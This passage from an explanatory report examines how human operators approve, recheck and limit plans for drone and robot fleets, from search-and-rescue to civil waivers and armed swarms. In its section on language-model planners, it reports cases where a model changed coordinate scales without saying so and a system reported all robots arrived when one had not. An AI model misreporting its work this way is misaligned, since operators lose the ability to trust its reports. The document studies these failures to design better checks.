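So that the software can detect stale plans, the planner should give each plan a version number and record its assumptions, including vehicle positions, battery levels, areas to avoid and the plan then in force. For the inlet, the record might read: "Plan 18, made at 10:04:10 to replace plan 17. Assumes the rotor drone has at least 19 minutes of power and the surface boat is at the headland." If the fleet is no longer following plan 17 when the operator accepts plan 18, the software must check plan 18 again.

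Each approval also needs an expiry time. Air traffic controllers already set one for some departures from airports without a control tower. In an example from Flying's *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, a pilot is cleared to leave at 16:20, and the clearance becomes void if the aircraft has not taken off by 16:30. A pilot still on the ground must then tell the controller by 16:40 what they intend to do. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 2. Departure Procedures*, controllers treat an aircraft as overdue and start a search if they hear nothing within 30 minutes of the void time. The expiry therefore withdraws permission and triggers a check on what happened.

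A plan should expire when the first of its assumptions fails. If the proposed search covers a circle 400 metres in radius, the boat could leave it after 80 seconds, but the rotor drone has only 60 seconds to spare. A plan that includes both should expire after 60 seconds, less the time needed to send it. In the queue model, 15% of plans wait longer than 60 seconds when the mean wait is 32 seconds, 34% when it is 56, and 67% when it is 150. The planner should update those plans while they are still in the queue, so that the operator does not spend 25 seconds reviewing a plan that has already expired. Unlike a veto window, an expiry never releases a plan, but a visible countdown could still make the operator rush.

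When the operator accepts the plan, the software should check its constraints again with current data. The check can be quick. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated mission with 24 robots and about 700 tasks in which checking took 384 seconds over 391 decisions, or about one second each. However, rechecking finds only the changes that have reached the planner's data. If the planner has no record of the helicopter's corridor, a route through it will pass both checks.

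A changed plan should return to the operator only if the change is material, meaning that it could have altered the operator's decision. Arriving at a floating object ten seconds late is probably not material. Sending a fixed-wing drone to the inlet instead of the rotor drone is material, even if the new plan scores better, because the operator may have accepted the old plan for the rotor drone's ability to hover. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change that needs no new approval. When two simulated robots had to deliver to the same point, the software moved each robot's destination 0.75 metres to one side, still well inside the delivery zone.

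If the definition of "material" is too broad, the operator may never finish reviewing. If material changes occur at random, once every five minutes on average, 83% of plans will have none during a 56-second wait, and 61% will have none during a 150-second wait. If they occur once a minute, those figures fall to 39% and 8%, and most plans come back for another review. One American system for sending departure clearances by data link treats every revision as material. It rejects any clearance that changes before delivery, and a controller has to read out the new one. This can work for one aircraft at a gate but would be slow for a fleet that replans every minute.

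The operator also has less to review if the planner changes only the part of the plan affected by a failure. Tang and colleagues' system finds the tasks connected to a failure through their order, timing, location or shared equipment, and repairs only those. In simulated missions with 12 robots, a version that could rewrite all the unfinished work caused an average of 152 disruptions per mission to tasks outside the affected part, while the limited repair caused none.

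Parts of a plan that depend on each other should start together or not at all. Suppose drone A is to leave the inlet and drone B is to take its place at the same height. If only B receives the plan, both drones end up at the inlet. The ground station can reduce this risk by sending both drones their new tasks to store, waiting until both confirm, and then sending the order to start. Some risk remains, because the order to start may also reach only one of them. A safer plan would have B set off only after A reports that it has left.

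All-or-none release also lets one poor radio link delay the whole fleet. If each of four vehicles has a 95% chance of answering immediately, all four do so only 81% of the time. Independent tasks should therefore be released separately. Tang and colleagues' system makes each change to its mission record completely or not at all, but their simulation did not include unreliable radio links, so it does not show how well this would work across real vehicles.

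A vehicle's confirmation should identify which plan it has received. In MAVLink, a set of standard messages for controlling drones, a vehicle sends an acknowledgement message to report whether an upload succeeded, according to MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*. MAVLink's *Dialect*, a list of messages still under development, includes a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the current plan. If the vehicle's checksum differs from that of the approved plan, the vehicle has the wrong version or a damaged copy.

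Some news will still arrive after release, so the operator needs a way to recall the plan. The screen should show the plan as active until the vehicle confirms that it has stopped following the plan. The vehicle may then need a fallback, because its previous plan may also be out of date. A recall also has to arrive early enough for the vehicle to act on it. If a drone is 20 seconds from the helicopter's corridor, and the radio link and the turn together take five seconds, the operator has 15 seconds to send the recall.

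### Releasing only the next task

A long plan is more likely to become stale because it depends on more assumptions. If each of the ten tasks in the coastal search has a 3% chance of going stale during the wait, independently of the others, there is a 74% chance that all ten are still valid afterward. For just the first task of each of the four vehicles, the chance is 89%. The planner could therefore release only each vehicle's next task and hold the rest until the vehicle is nearly ready for them.

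Chen and colleagues' system assigns about four tasks (some 16 smaller steps) at a time and recalculates as the situation changes. Each update took 0.6 seconds on average, whereas a commercial solver needed more than ten minutes to schedule 15 steps for five robots. By then, much of the schedule would have been out of date.

Coordination gets worse if the planner also plans only one task ahead. Suppose the rotor drone is two minutes from a floating object and three minutes from the inlet, which is in the opposite direction and which only the rotor drone can inspect. A fixed-wing drone is four minutes from the object. A planner that chooses the quickest next task sends the rotor drone to the object first, so it reaches the inlet only after seven minutes. A planner that plans both tasks together sends the rotor drone straight to the inlet and the fixed-wing drone to the object, so the fleet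 reaches both within four minutes.

The planner can avoid this mistake by planning all ten tasks and releasing them one at a time. But a vehicle that loses its radio link will have nothing to do after its current task, and even with a good link it may have to wait, as aircraft did in the outdoor tests of OPS-USERS. Some tasks also have to be released together. If a drone's next task is in a sector beyond the headland, the planner should not release the task unless the surface boat is there to relay messages.

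The operator could approve the whole plan once, and the software could then release the tasks one by one, rechecking each just before its release. This would take one approval instead of ten and would let the operator see why the rotor drone is flying past a nearby object. But the operator would have approved the last tasks long before the vehicles began them, so those tasks would need the most careful recheck.

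### Machine checks on plans from language models

Automatic checks matter more when a language model proposes the plan, because the plan may be wrong from the start. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,500 simulated tasks for groups of drones, using success criteria hidden from the models. A common method, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 30.6% of the tasks. A more structured method, with separate stages for observing, planning and verifying, completed 57.9%.

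A narrower job gives much better results. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), an operator describes a reconnaissance mission in one sentence and sees the proposed waypoints on a map before the drones leave. The system located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. Sautenkov and colleagues had moved the division of work among drones from the language model to ordinary code, because one model in a prototype had changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting the change, which shifted every route. The code makes the same assignment every time it receives the same waypoints.

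Other systems let the model propose any plan but check it before any robot acts. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes software that rejects any plan containing an action not on an approved list. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026), a program works out the robots' paths from the proposed plans, looks for conflicts, and sends details of any conflicts back to the language models so they can correct the plans. Chen and colleagues write the rules about task order as logical formulas, from which the software derives every permitted sequence. With these rules, their system had a success rate of 96%, compared with 76% for the best other method they tested.

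Tang and colleagues' system accepts proposals from language models, optimizers or simple rules, and applies the same checks to all of them. A proposal becomes part of the mission only if it passes six:

| Check | Example from the coastal search |
|---|---|
| Order | The drone finds the people in the water before it drops the raft |
| Capability | The vehicle inspecting the inlet can hover |
| Energy | The drone can finish and get home with its reserve intact |
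| Timing | The drone leaves the area before the helicopter arrives |
| Shared resources | Two drones do not need the same landing pad at once |
| Boundaries | A repair does not disturb tasks that are finished or protected |

In 30 simulated construction missions with 12 robots, the full system made no invalid commitments. Without the checks, it made an average of 26.7 per mission, though the number varied widely (standard deviation 51.4). The share of work completed was almost the same, at 92% with the checks and 90% without them, so a fleet that seems to be making good progress may still be breaking its rules.

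The zero counts only commitments that break rules of the kind the software checks. The result therefore shows that the checks work as intended and that removing them does harm, but not that they cover every danger. A formula based on travel and working time also scored the proposed assignments in these missions, so the figure of 26.7 does not measure how often language models make mistakes. Tang and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only if the data are current and cautious. If the system's figure for a drone's power is too high, an impossible plan will pass the checks.

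### What still needs a person

Tuzov and colleagues show how a plan can be valid and still not be what the operator asked for. They gave language models 44 test commands for a fleet of robots. When the answers had no fixed format, models running on the researchers' own computer produced plans that passed the checks 70% to 87% of the time, and larger or commercially hosted models passed about 90% to 93% of the time. But some checks were loose. One confirmed that the plan named the right robots and gave each a different destination, but not that these were the destinations in the command.

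The same group found further gaps in separate missions with 20 simulated robots. In three of 13 missions planned by a language model, the plan sent two robots to collect the same load. Both assignments were correctly formatted. The researchers added a rule to catch this kind of error. In another case, the operator asked for a column, but the plan put the robots side by side. The software accepted the plan because the positions were valid, so the robots formed the wrong shape.

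Another robot never left its starting point, yet the system reported that all the robots had arrived. The system had dropped that robot from the plan while replanning, then checked only the ones that remained. Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived. An approval gate could show the first three lists before release, so an operator would notice the missing robot without studying the routes.

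Software can therefore check whether a vehicle is able to do a task, has enough energy, will do things in the right order and will avoid known conflicts. It can also compare a plan with a command, provided the command is exact. A person is still needed to judge whether the plan serves its purpose, whether its priorities are right, and whether anything outside the data should change it. In the coastal search, software can confirm that the drone will reach the inlet with power to spare, but the operator has to judge whether the inlet is more urgent than a new report of a survivor, and to account for a helicopter they have only heard about on the radio.

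In five of the 11 unsuccessful missions in Sautenkov and colleagues' experiment, the language model placed no waypoint near the incident, so the drones flew valid routes over the wrong places. An operator who knew the area might have noticed the gap on the map, but the experiment involved no operators, so how often operators would notice is unknown. *CommandSwarm* recommends operator approval for sensitive tasks in real use, in addition to its automatic checks. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on robot swarms in emergencies, argues that control depends on what operators can see and whether they can challenge and override the system, and that having a person in the loop is not enough.

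These checks can reduce the number of approvals and still leave the operator busy. Chen and colleagues report that their system cut operator interventions by 77%, but the operator still performed 140 actions in the 11-minute simulation, or about one every five seconds. Although the operator had less planning to do, most of these actions involved identifying or confirming what the robots had seen, and the plans depended on that information.

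### When a later command works better

A robot swarm sometimes performs better if the operator waits before giving the next command. Each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours instead of a route of its own, and a new command can disturb the group if it comes before the robots have settled. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014). They prove that it exists for a class of mathematically simple systems and develop a method for calculating when best to give the command.

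Suppose a line of robots is moving towards a position 80 metres away and covers half the remaining distance every ten seconds, so it slows down as it gets closer. As the robots set off, the operator decides they should stop at 64 metres instead. If the operator gives the command at once, the robots need six halvings, or 60 seconds, to come within one metre of the new position. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the robots have already covered 60 metres because they were aiming farther ahead, and they need only two more halvings, so they finish after 40 seconds in total. If the operator waits 30 seconds, the robots overshoot by six metres and finish after about 56 seconds in total.

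Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, gives an example in which an immediate command split a swarm and only four robots reached the new goal, while a later command brought the whole swarm there. In another example, a command given after 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time to give it was after 20.6 seconds. Sycara also reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command.

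The evidence from experiments with people is more mixed. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots in search of targets. When messages took ten seconds to travel each way, people gave fewer commands, an average of 17.8 compared with 27.8 without the delay, which helped keep the swarm connected. But the old information made their search worse, and they found 16.7 targets instead of 19.9 (p = 0.021). With the same delay but a display that predicted where the robots would be, they found 18.9, which was not significantly different from the result without a delay.

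*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that operators could come close to the best timing with practice, and that a display showing how far the robots had agreed on their movements could help. The harm done by a mistaken command also depends on how strictly the robots follow it. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) simulated an operator who steered a swarm towards a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. At least 80% of the robots were lost when the operator had strong influence, and at most 21% when the influence was weaker.

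This suggests separating approval from release rather than slowing approval down, because the time an operator happens to take is unlikely to be the best delay. Air traffic controllers already do this when they give a pilot a release time, the earliest time the aircraft may leave. In the coastal search, the operator could approve a drone's new task now and have the planner release it when the drone finishes its current strip of sea, so that the drone does not have to come back to finish the strip. The software would recheck the plan at release.

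## Limits approved in advance, and their use in civil fleets

An operator can approve limits before the mission and let the system release any plan that stays within them at once, without queueing it for approval. For the coastal search, the limits might set where each vehicle may go, how much battery it must keep and which tasks it may do. The operator does most of the judging before the mission, when no vehicle is waiting, but has to do it without seeing the actual plans.

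### Delegating a task with constraints

Doherty, Heintz and Landén, in *A Delegation-Based Collaborative Robotic Framework*, describe a system of this kind from Linköping University in Sweden. Each request specifies who delegates the task, who receives it, the task itself and the constraints on it. The task has a goal and may include a plan for reaching it. A drone told only to check the inlet for survivors can choose its own route and timing, but it has much less freedom if the operator adds waypoints, speeds and a deadline. The operator can therefore decide how much autonomy to allow for each task.

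Constraints are conditions that software can check before a vehicle moves. For a flight, the arrival time equals the start time plus the distance divided by the speed, and the speed must lie between the aircraft's minimum and maximum. A drone that is 6,000 metres from the inlet and can fly at 15 to 25 metres per second will take between 240 and 400 seconds to get there. If the operator wants it there within 300 seconds, it must fly at 20 metres per second or faster. Getting there within 180 seconds would require about 33 metres per second, which is above the drone's maximum, so the software has to find another vehicle or report that the task is impossible.

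A vehicle that accepts a task can delegate parts of it to other vehicles, along with the task's constraints. The operator therefore has to state a limit only once, and it applies to whichever vehicle does the work.

The vehicles divide the parts by bidding, as in the contract net protocol, an older method in which one machine announces a task, others bid and the best bidder gets it. In the Linköping system, a bid is the extra cost of adding the task to what the vehicle already has to do. After each award, the software checks whether all the constraints can still be met together. If not, it undoes earlier awards and tries again.

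In an example from Doherty and colleagues, two unmanned aircraft have to take supplies to five disaster survivors. The first allocation would take 58 minutes, much longer than the operator expected, so the operator adds a limit of 30 minutes. The software tries to give the last delivery to a different aircraft, including an idle one that the operator is allowed to borrow from a second operator. When this fails, it goes back as far as the loading of the supplies and finds an allocation within the limit. The mission starts only after the operator has inspected and approved the new allocation.

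The operator in this example approves the result of the bidding, whereas in OPS-USERS the operator approves the tasks and the vehicles bid afterwards. The first allocation broke no rules because the operator had not set a time limit for the mission. People often realize they have a limit only when they see a plan that breaks it. The planner could therefore show the operator a few sample plans before the coastal search, and the operator could turn each objection into a new limit.

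### Plays and types of task

A playbook is a set of named manoeuvres, or plays, that an operator can start with one command. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) tested three plays with six pairs of young men who often played video games. Each pair shared three or five simulated aircraft, with one member watching a building entrance and the other a stretch of road. The first play sent aircraft to circle a point and aim their cameras at it, and the second sent them along a road. The third locked the cameras on a target and prepared a laser and a weapon, which the participant still had to fire. The pairs also worked without plays, both entirely by hand and with tools that only helped them manage the cameras.

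| Measure | By hand | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Armed targets attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Plays did not score significantly higher overall than working by hand, although the abstract describes them as better overall. They did significantly improve the marking of civilian vehicles, and in the urban area they cut the time to attack a target from about 65 seconds to 33. Participants answered fewer messages with plays than by hand, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly. With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate overall benefit. The plays matched the mission closely, and a playbook will help less in situations it has no play for.

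Operators know roughly what a play will do, so they have less to review. But the same play can produce different routes. In the experiment, the software calculated the flight path for the road play from where the aircraft were when the participant called the play. A play called "inspect the inlet" could be harmless for a drone starting from the west but send one starting from the east across the helicopter's corridor. Plays therefore also need limits on area and height.

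Limits can also be set by type of task, as in a system designed by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, where the type of task determines whether the software must request authorisation. In the coastal search, the vehicles might search without approval but would always need it to drop the life raft. This rule is easy to remember and check, but it is crude, because it treats inspecting the inlet the same way whether or not the route crosses the corridor.

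### Three tiers of approval

A designer can combine these ideas by sorting plan changes into three tiers. The system releases some changes at once, releases others unless the operator objects, and holds the rest until the operator approves them. The tier depends on whether the vehicles can undo the change, how much harm it could do before they do, and how far it departs from the last plan the operator approved.

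| Change in the coastal search | Can the vehicles undo it? | Possible harm | Departure from the approved plan | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search two empty sectors in the opposite order | Yes | A few minutes lost | Same drone and area | Release at once |
| Send a drone to recharge early | Yes | A few minutes lost | Same tasks, slightly later | Release at once |
| Give a floating object to the other fixed-wing drone | Yes | A few minutes lost | Different drone of the same type | Release at once |
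| Postpone a sector by 15 minutes to check a new report | Yes, but the lost time is gone | A later search of that sector | New task, old one delayed | Open to veto |
| Move the surface boat away from the headland | Only if the radio links hold | Drones lose contact | Relay task abandoned | Approval |
| Fly to the inlet by a route outside the approved area | Not after a collision | Loss of a helicopter crew | New airspace | Approval |
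| Drop the life raft | No | The only raft wasted | None, if the plan includes the drop | Approval |

If the three tests put a change in different tiers, the strictest tier applies. The raft drop still needs approval, even if it is exactly what the operator approved an hour earlier, because it is irreversible.

The veto tier should contain only changes that would be tolerable if nobody read them, because some will go out unread. A change that could kill someone does not belong in this tier, even if it is probably safe.

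The tiers can save the operator a lot of time. Suppose that of 80 changes an hour, 60 go out immediately, 12 are open to veto and eight need approval. With 25-second reviews, reading only those 20 changes instead of all 80 cuts the mean wait from 56 seconds to 29.

The saving depends on the software putting changes in the right tier, which it may not do when its data omits a hazard such as the helicopter's corridor. The operator can reduce this risk by marking the areas where drones may fly, such as the six sectors and a few lanes between them. A shortcut to the inlet outside those lanes then needs approval, which gives the operator a chance to remember the helicopter. If the operator marks only the areas to avoid, the drones may fly through any hazard the operator forgot to mark.

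This does not help if the helicopter later starts using one of the approved lanes, so the limits need to lapse under set conditions. A simple rule is that when another aircraft joins the search, every new route needs approval until the operator has redrawn the map. Vehicles already in the air also need a safe place to wait, because cancelling permission for new plans does not stop the plans they are already following.

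### Small changes that add up

Several permitted changes can together produce a plan that nobody would have approved. Suppose the system may release a change without approval if it moves a search area by no more than 200 metres. Ten such changes in the same direction could leave a drone searching two kilometres from where the operator sent it, although each change was within the limit.

The software should compare each new plan with the last one the operator approved, rather than with the plan immediately before it. If the limit is 500 metres, the third move of 200 metres then needs approval. Small delays can also add up. A planner that always finds something slightly more valuable to do first could postpone the search of the least promising sector by three minutes ten times in a row, so that it starts half an hour late. This can be prevented by giving each approved task a deadline that does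 not move when the task is postponed.

Changes to different vehicles can also cause problems in combination. Suppose each of the three drones may reach the landing strip with as little as four minutes of battery left, and each landing occupies the strip for three minutes. If all three arrive together with only four minutes left, the second has to wait three minutes and the third six, two minutes longer than its battery lasts. Each drone kept to its own limit, so only a check on the whole fleet would find the problem. The operator can also set limits for the whole fleet, such as a minimum of three minutes between arrivals.

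Even without drift, rare mistakes accumulate. If the system releases 60 changes an hour without review, and one in 500 is bad in a way the limits do not catch, the chance of at least one bad change during a three-hour search is about 30%. Stricter limits would lower this chance but send more changes to the operator.

The operator could review changes periodically instead of one at a time. Every 20 minutes, the screen could show the current plan beside the last one the operator approved, with the differences marked. At 25 seconds each, three such reviews an hour take 75 seconds, whereas reviewing all 60 changes would take 25 minutes. The vehicles can keep working during the review. However, each approved plan becomes the new baseline for measuring change, so an operator who approves out of habit could let the plan move far from the original over several reviews. The screen should therefore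 also show the original plan from time to time.

### Waivers for six drones

Regulators of civil drones also choose between approving flights and approving limits. In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small commercial drones do not normally let one person fly several at once. The FAA can grant a waiver, and when it does, it mostly sets limits.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Enhanced Patrol, a company in Tennessee, allows one pilot to supervise up to six drones. It limits height and weight and requires the company to use the type of drone and the control system described in its application. The drones must follow routes planned before the flight, inside a geofence, a software boundary that keeps them within the property or right of way named in the application. They must stay inside it even when returning home automatically.

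The waiver also requires that a failure in one drone's system not interfere with the others. Each drone must have an independent way to end its flight safely inside the area if the control system fails. Before operating, the pilot must survey the site, document a risk assessment and review the intended flight path. The FAA thus approves the limits, and the company and its pilot are responsible for the routes within them. The pilot can also fly a drone by hand when necessary.

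The certificate limits accumulated changes in much the same way as measuring from the last approved plan does. Enhanced Patrol may revise its operations manual on its own, but it must apply for an amendment if a revision contradicts its application. It may also add other types of drone if the procedures stay as the application describes them. Because every revision is compared with the application, the company cannot move far from it through a series of small revisions. However, the company makes this comparison itself. The FAA can ask to see the revised manual, but a revision that the company wrongly considers minor could take effect before anyone at the FAA reads it.

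Only the FAA can widen the limits. Its earlier *Certificate of Waiver* (2026), in force from January, generally required drones that were not near critical infrastructure to stay below 100 feet (30 metres) or close to the top of a nearby object, unless they had a system for detecting other aircraft. The August version raised the 100-foot limit to 200 feet. It also raised the maximum weight from 3.5 pounds (1.6 kilograms) to 10 pounds (4.5 kilograms) for a drone with a parachute, but kept the limit of six drones per pilot.

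Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, announced a similar waiver in May 2026 and argues that with six drones in the air, one pilot can support at least 18 installed systems. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so three drones can take turns filling one place in the air. This works only if the flights are spread evenly over the day and night. If a storm sets off alarms at ten properties at once, the pilot can still fly only six drones, and four properties have to wait.

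### Police and inspection drones

Waivers for up to four drones per pilot have spread quickly among American police forces. Player and Stoltz, who work for Skydio, report in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that the Las Vegas police received the first such approval for Skydio drones in September 2025. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. DroneXL (2026) reports that 12 more public safety agencies received approval in March, including the police in New York City and San Francisco.

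Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver* page lists the main limits for Las Vegas. The drones may fly up to 200 feet above the ground, or higher within 50 feet of a structure, and no more than three miles away. They may fly over people only if they carry a parachute.

Within these limits, the pilot decides where each drone goes, and a routing program works out how it gets there, taking account of terrain, buildings, height limits and the customer's preferences. If a second emergency call comes in as the first ends, the pilot can send another drone to it while the first flies home and lands by itself. For inspections and security patrols, the pilot starts up to four preprogrammed missions and watches their progress. In the terms used for the coastal search, the pilot approves an assignment but usually not a route.

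The pilot can still take manual control of a drone with one click, or command the whole fleet to pause, descend when a crewed aircraft approaches, or return and land. A pilot who notices a low-flying helicopter therefore does not have to deal with four drones one after another. These commands help only if the pilot notices the problem, though, and the MIT experiment found that most waiting came from needs that operators had not noticed.

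Player and Stoltz write that the FAA requires applicants to explain how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Skydio answers that its software takes over most of the flying. Player and Stoltz give no measurements of how quickly a pilot notices trouble with one drone while dealing with another, which would be better evidence. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA analyses each system separately and typically limits public safety pilots to about four drones. Some delivery and farming drones already had approvals. Earlier studies found a similar limit when operators had to consent to mission decisions, but the figures are not directly comparable because police pilots do not approve every change of route.

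### New American rules and the European approach

The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight without waivers. According to Holland & Knight (2025), it would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and flying up to 400 feet (120 metres) above the ground. Operators would need an FAA permit or certificate. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the proposed requirements as performance-based, meaning they would set the results a system must achieve and leave more of the method to the operator. The requirements would also cover outside services that manage drone traffic.

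The National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes how the proposal would move most of the responsibility from the individual pilot, who has it under Part 107, to the organisation. The organisation would have to manage safety, maintenance and oversight of its flights. This would suit pre-approved limits, since a pilot who supervises four drones during a shift may not have chosen the drones' limits.

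The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet in force on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, companies still need a waiver to have one pilot fly several small drones under Part 107.

In the European Union, the approval a drone operation needs depends on its level of risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no permission in advance, but the pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. An operator who wants one pilot to supervise several drones beyond sight generally needs an authorisation in the "specific" category. The operator submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority, which can set conditions on the crew, the area and the equipment. An organisation that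 holds a light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate can authorise its own operations within the terms of the certificate, so the authority approves how the organisation sets limits instead of approving each set of limits.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis rely even less on approval of individual plans. The passenger chooses a destination, and the car plans its route and drives there without waiting for anyone to approve the plan. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person controls the car from a distance, while in remote assistance, a person gives it information or advice when it cannot handle a situation alone.

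Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calls its remote assistants "fleet response". According to the company, a car that meets a confusing set of traffic cones can send them its camera pictures and a question. The assistants may tell it which lanes are closed or suggest a path, but the car's software stays in control and decides how to use the answer.

| Fleet | Limits set in advance | What a person decides during operations | What the software decides |
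|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Patrol's drones | Area, height, weight, six drones per pilot | The routes, before each flight | How to follow the route |
| Las Vegas police drones | Height, range, weather, four drones per pilot | Which call each drone goes to | The route there and back |
| Driverless taxis | Where and in what conditions the service runs | The destination, and answers to the car's questions | The route and all the driving |

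Asking an operator for a fact can be quicker than asking for approval, because the operator does not have to judge a whole plan. In the coastal search, the operator could say in a few seconds whether other aircraft were near the inlet, but a request to approve one drone's route might not make them think of the helicopter.

This works only if the software detects that it is missing a fact. A car that wrongly identifies a closed lane as open will not send a question, and a planner with no record of the helicopter may not ask about it. The planner could instead ask at fixed points, such as whenever a route enters airspace that no drone has used in the past half hour. Unlike many vehicles, a car can often stop and wait for an answer, although it may block the road. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying while it waits, so the planner would have to send the question well before the drone reached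 the inlet.

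## Approval in armed fleets

The use of armed drones usually involves three decisions that a person may approve: sending vehicles to an area, assigning a vehicle to a target, and carrying out the strike. A system can require a person's approval for one of these and not for the others. Debates about whether there is "a human in the loop" often treat them as a single decision.

### Three separate approvals

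Suppose a commander hears that enemy trucks are using a disused quarry and sends four armed drones there. An hour later, a drone's camera shows a truck, and an operator marks it as a target. A few minutes after that, a drone is in position and the operator permits the strike.

| Approval | What the person can know | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Send drones to the quarry | Earlier reports and pictures, and where civilians and friendly forces are supposed to be | Who is in the quarry, and whether the trucks are still there |
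| Assign a drone to the truck | What this truck looks like and what it is doing | The truck may leave, people may approach it, or another drone may take over |
| Permit the strike | The truck and its surroundings now, as far as the camera shows them | Little, because only the last moments of flight remain |

At each successive approval, the information is fresher but there is less time to use it. Before the drones leave, the commander can consult a lawyer and compare several reports. At the last approval, the operator may see a bus pull up beside the truck, but has no time to find out whether the original report about the trucks was wrong. A careful decision at one approval therefore cannot fully make up for a careless one at another.

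The second approval may cover the target but not the drone, because software often chooses the drone. This is usually harmless, but replacing the drone can delay the strike. If the first drone fails a minute from the target and its replacement needs ten minutes to get there, the operator's view of the surroundings is ten minutes old when the second drone attacks. Approval of a target should therefore expire, like approval of any other plan, unless a person must also permit the strike just before it happens.

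### Systems in use and on trial

Ukrainian companies already supply software that lets one operator direct several armed drones. One example is Pasika, made by Sine Engineering. Drones using it find their own way to a predefined area and circle there until an operator tells them to strike targets that the operator has identified, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. People therefore choose the area, the targets and when to strike.

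Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success with a small swarm in September 2025. One operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. Fink and Westlake (2026), who are developers of the system, write in *NATO Drones* that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. Both accounts can be true if the software carries out the attack after the operator decides. In that case, the "final" decision is the last one a person makes, and it may come some time before the strike.

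In January 2026, the US Department of War (the new name of the Department of Defense) released a video of a test in its Swarm Forge programme. According to the Polish technology site CHIP, one soldier supervised three small drones that struck three separate targets at the same time with live munitions. The operator selected the targets, which also permitted the strikes, and software called Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion, carried out the rest of the attack. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target.

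In a Swedish trial, a drone chose its own target, whereas the Ukrainian and American operators made that choice themselves. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. Such a map can limit where a drone attacks.

The Pentagon also wants a single operator to control different kinds of unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. In November 2026, it announced progress on software for this, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which companies are competing to build for prizes of up to $100 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a plan for commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. At the launch in January, the Pentagon's innovation unit promised to preserve human oversight. This could mean any of the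 three approvals, and ExecutiveGov does not report which the software will require.

Plain-language orders can also go wrong before anyone approves the plan. A commander may tell the software to keep the drones away from a village and not notice that the software has left out the farms at the edge. The operator would need to see the boundary on a map before releasing the drones.

| System | What a person decides | What the software decides |
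|---|---|---|
| Pasika | The area, the targets and when to strike | The route to the area |
| Swarmer | The target and whether to attack it | Which drone is best placed, and how to carry out the attack |
| American test | The targets | How the drones share out and time the attacks |
| Swedish trial | The map | The target |
| Pentagon orchestrator | Effects, limits, timing and priorities | How to turn these into actions by the vehicles |

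The effect of a failed radio link depends on what the operator has already approved. A Pasika drone that loses its link while circling cannot receive an order to strike, so it should not attack unless it has other instructions. The Straits Times does not report what the drone does next. In the American system, each drone continues its assigned task even if it loses contact with the operator, according to CHIP. An enemy therefore cannot stop the attack by jamming the radio, but the operator also cannot call off a drone that has lost contact if civilians approach the target.

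A drone that selects its own targets can do so without a communications link. Unless its designers make it stop when the link fails, only the limits already stored on board restrict what it may attack.

### What the American directive requires

The US rules on autonomous weapons do not require a person to approve each strike. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this covers judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

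The directive separates weapons into two main classes according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it.

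Under this definition, the weapons in the American test were probably semi-autonomous, while a drone that chose its own target, as in the Swedish trial, would be autonomous (the directive does not apply to Sweden). The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may decide when to fire at a target that an operator has selected, so the directive does not require a separate approval just before the strike, even for this more restricted class.

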